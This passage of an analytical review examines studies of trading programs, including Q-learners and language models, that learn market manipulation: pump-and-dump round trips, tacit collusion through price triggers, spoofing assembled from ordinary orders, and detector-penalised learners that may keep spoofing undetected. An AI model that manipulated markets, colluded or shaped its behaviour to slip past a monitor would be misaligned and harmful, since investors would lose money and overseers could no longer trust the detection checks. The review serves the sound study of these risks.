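The profit formula doesn't include volatility, because random price movements cancel out on average. They don't cancel out in any one round trip, so a trader has to distinguish the profit from the random movements. The table gives each strategy's average profit, in ten-thousandths, over 1,000 simulated round trips at each of the three levels of volatility. For the rival optimiser, which had to estimate the coefficients from past orders, Tsaknaki and colleagues averaged its profits over 100 repetitions of the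 whole procedure.

| Strategy | Volatility 0.002 | Volatility 0.003 | Volatility 0.0168 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-speed plan, true coefficients | 13 | 14 | 32 |
| Optimiser, true coefficients | 23 | 25 | 48 |
| Optimiser, estimates from 5,000 orders | 13 | 1 | −4,082 |
| Optimiser, estimates from 500 orders | −1,071 | −2,562 | −5,942 |
| Learner, 500 practice episodes | 5 | 5 | 11 |

The higher averages at the highest volatility are due to luck. The two-speed plan's expected profit is about 0.0010 at every level, but the standard deviation of a single result rises from 0.0171 to 0.0257 and then 0.1442. It would therefore take about 1,100 round trips at the lowest volatility, 2,400 at the medium level and more than 75,000 at the highest for the expected profit to reach twice its standard error. Tsaknaki and colleagues assume that a large order takes 0.39 of a trading day. At that pace, 75,000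 round trips made one after another would take more than a century.

The highest volatility level may be too high, though. Tsaknaki and colleagues calculate 0.0168 as the volatility over a whole order, but then apply it at each of the 21 steps. Spread across the steps, it would be about 0.0037 per step, and the plan would need about 3,800 round trips. Their text and table of settings also disagree on the impact coefficients. The text puts the ratio of volatility to θ at 56 and to κ at 167, but the table's values swap the two ratios. If the text is right, the two-speed plan earns about 44 times as much. The opening exists either way, but these discrepancies make it hard to say how visible a similar one would be in a real market.

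The comparison between the learner and the estimating optimiser also needs care. At the lowest volatility, the optimiser with 5,000 orders earned more than the learner. Tsaknaki and colleagues count this optimiser as significantly profitable at medium volatility, but only 5 percent of its repetitions passed the test, about what chance would produce.

The optimiser's heavy losses with 500 orders probably come from trading far too much. Overestimating δ leads to smaller trades, which can't lose 0.25 per round trip in this market, but underestimating the temporary cost κ can cause losses that large because it makes large trades look cheap. A cautious trading firm would limit its trades when its estimates were this uncertain, so the learner beat a rather careless strategy.

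### How much the learner discovered

The spread of the learner's profits implies that it bought about 0.05 units per step, if its purchases were equal. Buying that amount for 20 steps and selling everything in the last step has an expected profit of about 0.00045, which is close to the maximum for that kind of plan. The two-speed plan earns about twice as much by spreading its selling over three steps. The learner never found this slower sale, and its final sale was forced by the rule that it must finish with no holding.

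A more basic problem is that the reward treats buying as a gain, although buying costs money. The version with the sign reversed matches a trader's cash flow, and its sell-first plan is just as profitable as buying first, which counts in the learner's favour. However, Tsaknaki and colleagues report only how this version traded during training, not what it earned.

Discounting is another explanation for selling first, and it doesn't involve price impact. The learner discounts later rewards by 1 percent per step, so a dollar paid at the last step is worth only about 82 cents at the first. If the reward is cash, this favours receiving money early and paying it back late, even if the program's trades never move the price. With the printed reward, the same discounting favours buying early.

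Neither version of the reward explains why the learner's trades became so small. Tsaknaki and colleagues calculate that the purchase size that earns the greatest immediate reward is the price divided by 2κ. At a price of 1, that is 1,667 units, far above the limit of 15. Something else in the training must have kept the trades small, possibly the learner's experience of price impact.

Some evidence counts against that explanation. The spread of the program's profits rises almost exactly in proportion to volatility, so the program must have traded about the same amounts at all three volatility levels. At the highest level, a typical purchase moves the price by about 0.00007, while chance moves it by 0.0168. Detecting the effect would take roughly 200,000 steps, and 500 episodes contain only 10,500. If Tsaknaki and colleagues trained the program separately at each level, it can't have learned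 those amounts from price impact at the highest one. This objection doesn't apply if they trained it once and then tested it at all three levels.

Training the same program with linear price impact would settle much of this. Not trading would then be the best plan, so a program that still bought for 20 steps and sold in the last would be following its reward instead of exploiting the market. Tsaknaki and colleagues report no such run, but Mizuta repeated his search with price impact switched off.

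### Whether the openings are real

Tsaknaki and colleagues accept the central sceptical point. They claim only that a learner can find an existing opening for manipulation, perhaps faster than someone who has to estimate the market's equations first, not that learning creates the opening. The importance of their claim therefore depends on whether real markets contain similar openings.

Measurements of price impact may suggest that they do, but the opening requires curved permanent impact, and much of the evidence that Tsaknaki and colleagues cite concerns the immediate effect of single trades. *Agent based models for latent liquidity and concave price impact* (2013) describes 15 years of mounting evidence that impact grows more slowly than order size, roughly as a square root. It also warns that "price impact" has several definitions, which depend on volume in very different ways.

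Gatheral and Schied consider linear permanent impact consistent with the data and cite a 2005 study of real orders by Robert Almgren and colleagues. Tsaknaki and colleagues took their ratios of volatility to impact from the same study, but not their exponent of 0.1. Huberman and Stanzl had similarly suggested that earlier estimates of curved impact meant either that manipulation was feasible in those markets, or that the researchers had confused immediate with permanent impact or wrongly assumed that impact was constant over time.

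Curved permanent impact wouldn't prove that manipulation could be profitable, either. *Permanent market impact can be nonlinear* (2013) sets out to construct a model in which the lasting effect of a whole order is curved but no round trip makes money on average. Whether a round trip is profitable also depends on how the market responds to each part of the order.

The sceptical case is weaker for experiments with trend followers. Huberman and Stanzl assume that other traders' orders are random and unrelated to the trader's earlier actions. That assumption fails with trend followers, because they buy in response to the price rise the trader caused. A pump and dump can therefore be profitable even when each order has linear impact, as in the ten-share example with followers, where every share moved the price by 0.1. People do chase rising prices in real markets, so a sceptic's remaining objection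 is that the modeller chose how many followers to include and how strongly they react.

A chance to manipulate prices that exists only in a simulator can still affect real markets. Gatheral and Schied warned that a trading algorithm might exploit a flawed impact model, "perhaps not even consciously on part of the agent", with the manipulation hidden inside a more complex strategy. Suppose a firm trains a program in a simulated market with δ = 0.1 and then uses it in a real market where impact is linear. The program would lose money on its round trips, but it would still push the price up and down until someone noticed the losses and stopped it.

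## The view that the greater danger is many traders learning at once

Losses would eventually expose a program trained in a faulty simulator, but a group of trained programs could damage a market while all of them profit. If several well-informed programs each trade a little less on what they know, prices reflect less of that information and every program earns more. Programs that react alike to the same signal can also push a price further than any of them would alone. Both can happen without a pump and dump or spoofing, so a regulator looking for those would miss them.

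The most detailed evidence concerns programs that hold back from trading aggressively. In the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) let Q-learning programs trade against each other and found that they earned more than traders should when competing with each other.

### Why informed traders gain by holding back

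The experiment extends Kyle's model of an insider who trades among noise traders. It has at least two insiders instead of one, and every period the same insiders trade a new short-lived asset, such as an option about to expire. It also adds information-insensitive investors, who know only the asset's average value and buy more the further the price falls below it. Dou and colleagues have in mind pension funds that hedge, or small investors who trade on chart patterns. The market maker tries to avoid both holding inventory and mispricing the asset.

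In the main setting, the information-insensitive investors sell 500 units for every dollar the price rises above average. The market maker can pass almost all orders on to them, so each unit bought raises the price by about 0.2 cents. Suppose two insiders learn that the asset is worth one dollar more than average. Ignoring noise, the paper's formulas give these results.

| Conduct | Orders | Price rise | Profits |
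|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 167 and 167 | $0.67 | $55.60 each |
| Both act as a cartel | 125 and 125 | $0.50 | $62.50 each |
| One cheats on the cartel | 187.5 and 125 | $0.625 | $70.30 and $46.90 |

When both traders compete, neither can earn more by changing only its own order, a situation economists call a Nash equilibrium. If each orders a quarter less, both earn an eighth more. But each could then earn still more by increasing its order at the other's expense. Restraint lasts only if something deters the traders from doing this or keeps them from discovering that it is profitable.

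Dou and colleagues measure collusion by where average profit falls between the two benchmarks:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

A Δ of 0 means full competition, and a Δ of 1 means a perfect cartel. A perfect cartel of two traders earns only 12.5 percent more than two competing traders, so even a high Δ means only a modest gain in profit.

### What the programs observe and choose

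Each program observes the previous period's price and value and the current period's value. It then picks one of 15 order sizes, ranging from slightly below the cartel's to slightly above the competitive one. It doesn't observe the other program's orders and has no information that another program exists. With 10 possible values and 31 price levels, there are 3,100 possible situations, so each program has 46,500 estimates to learn, one for each order size in each situation.

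The programs try random orders less often over time, but the decline is slow enough that each order size gets about 1.3 million random trials. Dou and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times and stopped a run only after every program's strategy had stayed the same for a million periods.

Profits were above the competitive level however much noise trading there was, but the reasons varied with the amount. Profits were highest when noise trading was very low or very high.

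When there is little noise, the last price reveals how the other program traded. After a dollar of good news, a price rise of 50 cents means both held back, and a rise of 62.5 cents means one didn't. The programs learned to trade cautiously after a moderate price move and aggressively after a strong one. Game theorists call this a price-trigger strategy, because a price beyond some threshold sets off a period of punishment.

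The two programs learned to place small orders by trial and error, not by reasoning. Early on, when both traded at random, large orders looked profitable. Once both were placing large orders, those orders earned little, and their estimated value fell until small orders looked better after a moderate price move. Small orders kept the next price move moderate too, so the same situations recurred and the habit grew stronger.

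Dou and colleagues tested this explanation by disturbing the trained programs. An unexpected noise order equal to 0.25 percent of a program's usual order had no effect on what the programs did next. Shocks of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 percent made them trade more aggressively in the next period by similar amounts, as expected if a threshold triggers the response. When the researchers forced one program to trade more for a single period, it gained immediately, but then both programs traded aggressively and lost. In the most convincing test, the researchers removed the last price from what the programs could observe. Δ fell to zero, so the extra profit in this market depended on being able to react to past prices.

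With a lot of noise, a program can infer little about the other from the last price. When one program was forced to increase its order, the other did not punish it, and the first program kept its gain. Profits still stayed above the competitive level because of an error in how the programs learn.

Suppose a large order earns 10 on average and a small one earns 9. If bad luck lowers the program's estimate for the large order to 8, the program switches to the small order and never corrects the estimate. If good luck raises the estimate to 12, the program keeps placing the large order and the estimate drifts back to 10. Underestimates therefore last longer than overestimates. Noise affects the profit on large orders most, so the programs wrongly abandon those orders. Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning, or "artificial stupidity", in contrast to the "artificial intelligence" of the price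 triggers.

The two kinds of collusion responded differently to the same changes in the market, which supports this distinction. When price triggers sustained the profits, more noise reduced collusion and a greater weight on future rewards increased it. When over-pruning sustained them, more noise increased collusion and the weight on future rewards made little difference.

Dou and colleagues also report that price triggers disappear when there are few information-insensitive investors, which they attribute to the market maker paying more attention to the asset's true value. Their experiments don't isolate that cause very well, because the trading programs may just have faced more noise relative to their orders. In these experiments, information-insensitive investors trade 5 units per dollar instead of 500, but the paper's pricing formula still gives the market maker's estimate of value a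 weight of only 0.4 percent. The market is therefore almost a copy of the main one at a hundredth of the size. Noise of 0.1 units in it matters as much as noise of 10 units in the main market, a level at which price triggers are already breaking down.

### Who pays, and how much

In the low-noise market, Δ was about 0.75, and each program earned about 54 per period. Each would have earned about 49 under competition and about 55 in a perfect cartel. Nearly all of this profit came from the information-insensitive investors, who lost about 108 per period. Most of that loss comes from trading against better-informed programs and would exist without collusion, which adds about 10.

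The loss of price efficiency is somewhat larger. Two competing insiders move the price by 67 cents for every dollar of news, and a perfect cartel moves it by 50. If the programs hold back equally and steadily, a Δ of 0.75 implies a move of about 58 cents, so the average pricing error grows from 33 cents to 42. Price informativeness, which the paper defines as the variance of informed orders divided by that of noise orders, falls by roughly a quarter.

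Liquidity also falls by the paper's measure, which is based on the share of an extra noise order that the market maker has to absorb. In the low-noise market, a perfect cartel doubles that share relative to competition, which halves measured liquidity, but the share is still less than a millionth of the order. A noise trader would hardly notice, since each unit moves the price by about 0.2 cents with or without the cartel.

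In the main high-noise market, noise traders lose 20 per period and information-insensitive investors lose 88. The noise traders' loss is the price impact times the variance of their orders, 0.002 × 10,000, so it would be the same if the programs competed. Collusion therefore increases only the information-insensitive investors' losses. In Kyle's original market, where the price depends only on the market maker's estimate of value, collusion would also hurt noise traders. By the standard formulas, they would lose about 6 percent more under a two-trader cartel than under competition.

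Adding traders makes collusion harder to sustain but increases the potential gain from it, relative to competitive profits. As Dou and colleagues increased the number of programs from two to nine, Δ fell, though in the low-noise market it did so only from four programs onwards. Prices also became more informative and the market more liquid. But nine competing insiders earn only 36 percent of what a cartel of nine would. Even a Δ of 0.1 would therefore raise their profits about 18 percent above the competitive level, nearly twice the percentage gain of the two programs with a Δ of 0.75.

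### Whether this is collusion

Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues say in their abstract that the traders have no agreement, communication or intent. Dou and colleagues instead define a collusive outcome by behaviour. Traders must earn more than they would if they competed, and each must be able to gain in the short term by trading more, at the others' expense.

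That definition may be too broad. Dou and colleagues concede that over-pruning might not count as collusion under the stricter standard in earlier work on pricing programs, which requires punishment, but argue that its effects on the market are much the same. That is right for the investors who pay, but the difference matters to a regulator because over-pruning is a mistake that costs the program's owner money. A firm that noticed the mistake would profit by placing larger orders, so the restraint could end without anyone enforcing competition. Price triggers are harder to get rid of because a program that abandons them is punished.

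In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) ran Q-learning programs in a version of Kyle's market without information-insensitive investors. The programs cut their trading most of the way from the competitive level to the cartel's. When Tran and Yu forced one program to trade more, the other never reacted, and the first gained 23 percent of a period's competitive profit. Programs trained to value only the current period traded even less, which rules out the threat of punishment as the reason for the restraint. In a market with little noise, the other program did react, but too weakly to make cheating unprofitable. These results support the over-pruning explanation. They don't test price triggers in the market where Dou and colleagues found them, because Tran and Yu left out the information-insensitive investors which that market requires.

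### Other algorithms and realistic training times

Over-pruning also seems easy to fix. Tran and Yu report that it disappears when a program updates its estimates for orders it didn't place, as well as for the one it did. Dou and colleagues object that such methods need a model of the market, which may be wrong. But a rough model would be enough in this market. A trader who knows that each unit moves the price by 0.2 cents can work out what an order of 167 would have earned on a day when they ordered 125. Trading firms already estimate their price impact, so I doubt that a well-run firm would make this mistake for long.

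Evidence from other algorithms is mixed. Some use deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table of estimates with a neural network. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) cites work by Cont and Xiong in which market makers trained this way settled on spreads above the competitive level. Tran and Yu cite another study in which deep learners set product prices closer to the competitive level than Q-learners do. *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (2024) finds no consensus on whether learning programs naturally come to collude. According to research it describes, both the high prices and the apparent punishments arise because the programs experiment at the same time and adjust slowly, and neither causes the other.

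Dou and colleagues tested many variations of their method. The extra profits persisted when they changed how fast the programs learned or how often the programs experimented, when the programs learned at different speeds from one another, and when the market maker also used Q-learning. Giving the programs a longer memory of prices strengthened the price triggers. But all of these tests used variations on one type of learner.

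Training time is a more serious difficulty. The programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. If each period lasted one second of a normal American trading day, the fastest case would take more than three years and the slowest more than 8,000. The simulated market never changes in that time, which would be true of few real markets.

Dou and colleagues reply that firms train programs in simulated markets before using them, so the learning needn't happen in real time. That answers the objection about speed, but their two programs learned together, each adapting to the other over millions of periods. Rival firms would train their programs separately, each against its own guess about the competition, and the experiments don't show that programs trained this way would hold back when trading in the same market. Dou and colleagues' case is stronger if both firms buy the same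 program, or if the programs keep learning after firms start using them.

### Language models as traders

Language models could create this similarity without joint training, since many firms might use the same few models. Tran and Yu tested about eleven prompted models as traders and trained several small ones with reinforcement learning.

The researchers' prompts described the market in plain words and asked for maximum profit, without mentioning competition, collusion or punishment. To check whether the traders punished each other, the researchers copied a running market, forced one trader in the copy to trade more for one period, and compared the other trader's behaviour in the two versions.

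None of the prompted models punished its rival unless instructed to, and they earned no more than competing traders would. Some still looked like a cartel because they ignored the amount of noise trading. Two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, each ordered 0.80 units per dollar of news in a market with little noise and 0.93 in one with four times as much. Sensible traders would have ordered four times as much in the second market as in the first. On a scale where 0 means competitive trading and 1 means a cartel, the pair scored −5.10 in the first market and 1.37 in the second, although their orders barely changed.

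This habit distorts prices in a way that the collusion scale doesn't show. Under the pricing rule that Tran and Yu used, the pair moved the price about 1.5 times as far as the news justified in the market with little noise, and only 44 percent as far in the market with more noise. Two copies that share a mistake can therefore overshoot in one market and underreact in another, without either responding to the other.

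The wording of the prompt explains a good deal of the traders' behavior. A single Qwen3-8B trader in the low-noise market ordered 0.66 units per dollar of news under the original prompt and 1.32 under a terse version with the same facts. Letting two copies exchange messages didn't produce a working cartel. About four in five messages proposed acting together, but none contained a threat, and no trader responded when the other cheated.

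Training produced cartel-like profits in one case, though largely by coincidence. Two copies of an even smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, learned to order exactly the number that their prompt gave as the asset's value. In their training market, this number happened to be close to the cartel's order, and they earned 1.15 times the competitive profit. They didn't react to each other, and the model placed the same orders when it traded alone. Another program, trained against a rival that punished large orders, also limited its orders when paired with its own copy. Neither copy punished cheating, so either would have profited by cheating alone.

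Punishment did emerge in a separate game in which two firms set product prices. Tran and Yu trained Qwen3-0.6B against a rival that often undercut it, and the model learned to match the cuts. In four of nine training runs, two copies of the trained model kept prices high and made a 10 percent cut unprofitable. Among the prompted models, only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reliably responded to price cuts, and it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. The trained models were small and most experiments had only two traders, so the results are weak evidence about larger populations or the strongest current models.

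Two other studies look at bubbles. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*, Henning and colleagues (2025) put language models in a laboratory market where people regularly produce bubbles. The models mostly priced the asset near its fundamental value. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) found that models followed whatever strategy their prompts assigned, including trend following, and that his simulated markets could produce bubbles. If models are prompted to follow trends, the prompts are partly the cause of any bubble that results.

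### Strategies that never settle

Price swings can also grow because traders keep revising their strategies. Mizuta, Yagi and Takashima (2022), in *Instability of financial markets by optimizing investment strategies*, added one such trader to a market of 1,000 simple traders with fixed rules. It compared the current price with an earlier one, then held 100 shares if the price had risen or a short position of 100 shares if it had fallen. It could change only how far back it looked, from 100 to 300,000 steps.

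Mizuta and colleagues first ran the market without this trader. They then used a backtest to find the setting that would have earned the most on those prices, and ran the market again with the trader using it. The trader's orders changed the prices, so a different setting now looked best, and they repeated the process. Every run used the same random numbers, so any change between runs came from the trader alone. The setting never converged and eventually cycled through the same values. When they added a second trader that bet against recent price moves and also revised its setting, both settings changed irregularly.

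The cycle is less surprising than it sounds, because with about 300,000 possible settings, a procedure that always gives the same answer for the same prices must eventually either stop changing or repeat itself. The experiment was needed to show that the process didn't stop. Two traders have about 90 billion combinations of settings, so behavior that looks irregular may be a cycle too long to see.

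Prices swung more widely with the trend-following trader than without it. But Mizuta and colleagues did not compare this trader with one that kept a fixed setting, so the wider swings may come mostly from trend following rather than from constant revision of the setting.

The experiment also suggests a cause other than many traders learning at once. A single trader was enough to keep the market from settling, because its backtest ignored its own price impact. Adding a second trader made the changes harder to predict but also raised the first trader's profits, so neither had an obvious reason to stop.

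### What the authorities observe and what they fear

Financial-stability authorities also worry that AI traders will behave alike, but most of their evidence so far is about adoption. In its October 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report*, the International Monetary Fund found that the share of algorithmic-trading patent applications with AI content rose from 19 percent in 2017 to more than 50 percent in each year since 2020. Dou and colleagues note that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning. Neither fact shows that AI traders have colluded or amplified a crash.

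The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned in November 2024 that widespread use of the same models and data could make firms trade alike and worsen market stress. It also said that authorities lack good data on how firms use AI. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that programs might learn that periods of stress are profitable and act to make them more likely. The committee described this as a risk to watch for and did not claim to have seen it in a market.

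## How much depends on the actions the builder allows

A trading program can only choose among the actions its builder gives it. If one of those actions is already a manipulation, the program has little to discover, and the result mostly reflects the builder's setup. The result is stronger evidence that programs can learn to manipulate unprompted when every available action is ordinary and the program still combines them into a manipulation. Researchers have built experiments at several points between these extremes.

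### Spoofing as a ready-made move

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) treats spoofing as a single move in something like a board game. Its trader deals in two futures contracts in a rising market and tries to hold as many of both as possible. Each square on a grid of two rows and three columns stands for a level of portfolio growth, and buying or selling a contract moves the trader one square. The goal is the top right corner. The top middle square is blocked because nobody is offering the contract the trader needs to pass that way.

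On each turn, the trader can make one of four honest moves, make a manipulative version of one, or wait. A manipulative move shifts the obstacle down to the bottom row. This shift represents a fake order that draws in other traders. From the top left corner, the trader can then reach the goal in two moves, instead of the four needed to go around the obstacle honestly.

The model contains no other traders. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues set a penalty of 1 for each move and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and discounted later rewards by 5 percent per move. They then calculated the best move from every square. Spoofing was best from the top left corner because the rules made it a shortcut. When they raised the penalty for a manipulative move to 4.53, as if a regulator had imposed a fine, the best plan used only honest moves.

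That figure follows from the layout of the grid. If the trader keeps collecting 1 at every step after reaching the goal, the goal is worth 20. From the top left corner, the honest route is worth 12.58, and the shortcut 17.10 before subtracting the penalty for the spoof. Spoofing is therefore worthwhile at any penalty below 4.52, and the fine is just above that. Making the spoof unreliable deters the trader less. By the same arithmetic, a fake order that works half the time is still better than the honest route, but one that works a tenth of the time isn't.

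This is a reasonable model of deterrence, but it provides very little evidence about discovery. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues acknowledge that spoofing might not be the best plan on a different grid, in which case they would have had no spoofing to analyse. They also tried the strategies on recorded closing prices of two American share indexes. Spoofing earned 7.68 percent on average over 92 days, against 6.85 percent for honest trading. But recorded prices can't respond to a fake order, so that advantage depended on an effect the researchers had assumed.

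### A spoof put together from ordinary orders

The program in *Learning Not to Spoof* had more to learn. Byrd simulated a market with 500 zero-intelligence traders, 500 value traders (also called fundamental traders) and 10 order-book readers, which a large fake order can mislead.

Byrd first wrote a spoofing program by hand. It buys shares, places large buy orders slightly below the best bid, and waits for other traders to raise their bids. It keeps moving the fake orders so that they stay near the bid but nobody trades against them. Then it sells its shares and cancels the fake orders. In 1,160 simulated trading days, with various settings, the program made money and hurt the order-book readers.

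Byrd then wrote an honest strategy and a spoofing strategy as fixed rules, using only the observations and actions that the learner would later have. The honest rules earned $517 a day and the spoofing rules earned $48,627. Byrd therefore knew before training that the learner's actions allowed very profitable spoofing.

The learner used Q-learning. It observed yes-or-no facts about its situation, such as whether it held shares, whether it could sell them at its target profit, and whether the market had moved away from its waiting orders. It could do six things:

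- buy at once
- place a buy order slightly below the current price
- sell everything it held
- cancel its waiting orders
- replace its waiting orders at a new price
- do nothing

Its reward was the gain or loss in dollars each time it sold, minus a small charge for every message to the exchange.

A restricted version could only buy or sell immediately, or do nothing. Byrd trained it for ten simulated days, measured its profit over another ten, and repeated this ten times. The trader earned about $405 a day and lost money on only 5 percent of days. A spoofing detector scored its sequences of actions at almost exactly 0 on a scale from 0 to 1.

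Byrd then gave the learner all six actions without changing its goal. Its average detector score rose to 0.755, and its profit rose roughly 60- to 300-fold, depending on the size of its waiting orders. The table gives average daily results in dollars.

| Size of waiting order (shares) | Learner | Each of the nine slower readers | Fastest reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 23,644 | −118,565 | 63,851 |
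| 1,000 | 100,450 | −293,520 | 20,455 |
| 1,250 | 119,480 | −499,619 | −73,265 |
| 1,500 | 120,997 | −546,697 | −101,012 |
| 2,000 | 96,195 | −614,292 | −143,260 |
| 2,500 | 61,764 | −756,587 | −214,718 |

Larger orders misled the order-book readers more, but the learner's profit peaked with orders of 1,500 shares and had roughly halved by 2,500. The learner also had rare but very large losses. Byrd suspects these happened when someone accepted a fake order, which costs the learner more when the order is large. With orders of 750 shares, the fastest order-book reader earned almost three times as much as the learner.

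With orders of 1,500 shares, the ten readers together lost about 5 million dollars a day. The learner made only about 2.4 percent of that, so its profit is a poor measure of the damage it did. Nearly all the rest went to the zero-intelligence and value traders, seemingly because the misled readers were buying at inflated prices from anyone who would sell. Byrd suggests instead that these traders gained because the readers could no longer exploit them. That seems less likely, because the readers as a group were losing about 12,900 dollars a day even beside the honest trader and so had no overall profit to give up.

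### What the restriction removed

Byrd attributes the restricted learner's good conduct to its inability to cancel orders. But it couldn't place waiting orders either, so the experiment doesn't show which restriction mattered. Testing a learner that could place waiting orders but had to leave them in place for, say, a minute would have helped separate the two effects. Training the unrestricted learner in a market without order-book readers would also have helped, since any remaining profit could not have come from misleading them.

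The same restriction does not prevent manipulation in every market. Mizuta's program also had only three choices, and its search still found a pump-and-dump strategy. The other traders probably explain the difference. Byrd's market has no trend followers that a program could draw in just by buying, and the few traders that can be misled watch the orders waiting to be filled.

Other learners have also manipulated prices without using waiting orders. In *Decoding the Game* (2024), a dissertation on market manipulation, informed traders that use Q-learning learn to place market buy orders that trigger buying by uninformed traders. The learner that Tsaknaki and colleagues trained needed no other traders, because the price-impact formula alone made its round trips profitable. Removing an action blocks only the manipulations that need it, and a builder may not have thought of the others.

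Byrd's learner had to discover by itself how to spoof. Nobody told it to do so or rewarded it for spoofing as such. It had to learn to buy first, place further buy orders that were not meant to be filled, keep them close to the market, and sell before cancelling them. No single step shows the purpose of the sequence.

However, the sequence was not hard to find. With seven yes-or-no facts and six actions, the learner had to make at most 768 estimates, compared with 46,500 for each program in the collusion experiments by Dou, Goldstein and Ji. Some of the options also suited a spoofer well. A single action replaced all the waiting orders at a new price, and one of the yes-or-no facts showed when this was necessary. Including both is easy to defend, because an honest trader who wants to buy patiently could also use them.

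Letting the learner place new buy orders while it already holds shares is harder to defend. Byrd limited the learner to a set number of shares, so once it held that many, further buy orders had no legitimate use. Blocking them at that point would have prevented this spoof and probably very little legitimate trading.

### Two ways to correct the learner

Byrd tried two methods of teaching the learner not to combine actions into a spoof, instead of removing actions. Both relied on the detector, a neural network that examines 20 consecutive orders and cancellations from one trader. Byrd trained it on simulated data in which about 3 percent of the examples came from the hand-written spoofing program. The final version made 37 mistakes on roughly 520,000 new examples. Of the inputs Byrd tried, the best combination was whether each action was an order or a cancellation and whether it was on the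 buying or the selling side. The detector ignores order price and size.

The first correction reduces the reward for a profitable sale. If r is the profit and D the detector's score, the learner receives

r′ = r · (1 − D)

A sale that makes 1,000 dollars at the end of a sequence with a score of 0.9 counts as only 100 dollars.

The second correction re-ranks the actions before the learner chooses one. Normally, the learner picks each action with a probability proportional to e^Q, where Q is its estimate of the reward that will follow. Under re-ranking, the detector gives each action a score D by evaluating the recent history as if the learner had already taken that action, and the probability becomes proportional to e^(Q · (1 − D)). If two actions have estimates of 3 and 1, the learner would normally choose the first 88 percent of the time. If the detector gives the first action a score of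 0.9 and the second a score of 0, that falls to 33 percent.

The corrected learners earned less than the uncorrected one and scored far lower on the detector. The table compares them with Byrd's other traders, with earnings again in dollars per day. The uncorrected learner is the one with waiting orders of 2,500 shares.

| Trader | Detector score | Profit | Loss of each slower reader |
|---|---|---|---|
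| Honest rules | 0.000 | 517 | 1,654 |
| Restricted learner | 0.000 | 405 | 1,776 |
| Spoofing rules | 0.842 | 48,627 | 158,853 |
| Unrestricted learner | 0.755 | 61,764 | 756,587 |
| Learner with reduced reward | 0.072 | 19,987 | 86,130 |
| Learner with re-ranked actions | 0.043 | 21,871 | 83,964 |

Byrd concludes that the corrected learners earned respectable profits without learning to spoof. They also avoided the very large losses that the uncorrected learner sometimes suffered, and other traders' profits became much less volatile.

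The last column makes that conclusion doubtful. Each of the nine slower readers still lost about $84,000 to $86,000 a day, more than fifty times what they lost when trading alongside the honest trader. That is over half of what they lost to the rules Byrd wrote specifically to spoof. The corrected learners earned about forty times as much as any honest trader in the experiment. Byrd credits these profits to the learners' wider choice of actions, but patient buying at slightly better prices doesn't obviously explain profits that large, or such heavy losses among traders who rely on the order book.

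The corrected learners may have learned a form of spoofing that the detector didn't recognise. The detector was trained on one hand-written program and had no data on order size, which is much of what misleads traders who read the order book. A learner could place large buy orders and still keep its score low if its sequence of orders and cancellations didn't resemble that program's. Byrd acknowledges that the method can only discourage behaviour the detector recognises.

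A large buy order can mislead the readers even if its owner is willing to buy, so the readers' losses don't prove that spoofing continued. The learners' orders would help settle the question. If the learners regularly placed large buy orders while holding shares and cancelled them just after selling, they were still spoofing. Another test would be to hide the learners' waiting orders from the readers and see whether the learners still profited. Byrd reports only profits and detector scores for the corrected learners.

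The size of the penalty is another reason to suspect that the reduced reward left some spoofing in place. The spoofing rules earned 94 times as much as the honest ones, so the detector would have to remove about 98.9 percent of the reward to make spoofing less rewarding than honest trading. The detector gave the spoofing rules an average score of 0.842, which would still leave spoofing with about 15 times the reward of honest trading. The penalty is large enough only if the detector is almost certain at the moment of sale, and a learner gains a great deal from any variation that makes the detector slightly less certain.

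Re-ranking has a different weakness, because multiplying a negative estimate by a small number brings it closer to zero. An action with an estimate of −2 and a detector score of 0.9 counts as −0.2, so the warning makes the learner more likely to take it.

A limit on order size might have achieved nearly as much as either correction, without requiring a detector. With waiting orders of 750 shares, the uncorrected learner earned 23,644 dollars a day and each slower reader lost 118,565, which is close to the corrected learners' results.

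### Taking a loss to move a benchmark

A program with the right incentive doesn't need fake orders or followers. Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman (2019), in *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation*, gave one trader a contract whose value depended on the market's average price. Its total profit was

trading profit + H · B

where B is the benchmark, the average price of all trades in the session, and H is the size of the contract. They set H at 40 units when the trader gained from a higher benchmark and at −40 when it gained from a lower one. No trader could hold more than 10 units of the asset itself, so the contract was four times as large as the biggest possible holding.

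The market had ten background traders and one manipulator. All of them used a version of the zero-intelligence strategy to price orders for one unit at a time. The manipulator then shifted its price in the direction that helped its contract, by an amount it chose from 0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000. The asset was worth about 100,000 on average.

Shearer and colleagues tested three market conditions, with the manipulator pushing the benchmark up in some runs and down in others. They looked for Nash equilibria among the available strategies and ran each combination at least 50,000 times. In every setting they found an equilibrium in which the manipulator chose a shift of 2,500. The background traders could change how readily they accepted a visible offer, but nobody tried to defend the benchmark.

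A simplified calculation shows why the size of the contract matters. If a session has N trades and the manipulator moves the price of one of them by d, the average price moves by d/N. The manipulator gains 40d/N on the contract and loses d on the trade, so if nothing else changes, it profits only when there are fewer than 40 trades. Its orders can also create extra trades at unusual prices or affect other traders' prices, which would make a profit possible in a busier market. The incentive to manipulate is strongest when the contract is large and the asset is thinly traded.

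In the simulations, the manipulator lost money on its trades but made a larger profit on the contract. The background traders gained because the manipulator bought from them at high prices or sold to them at low ones. The people who lost money overall were outside the market, holding the other side of the contract, and the model doesn't include them.

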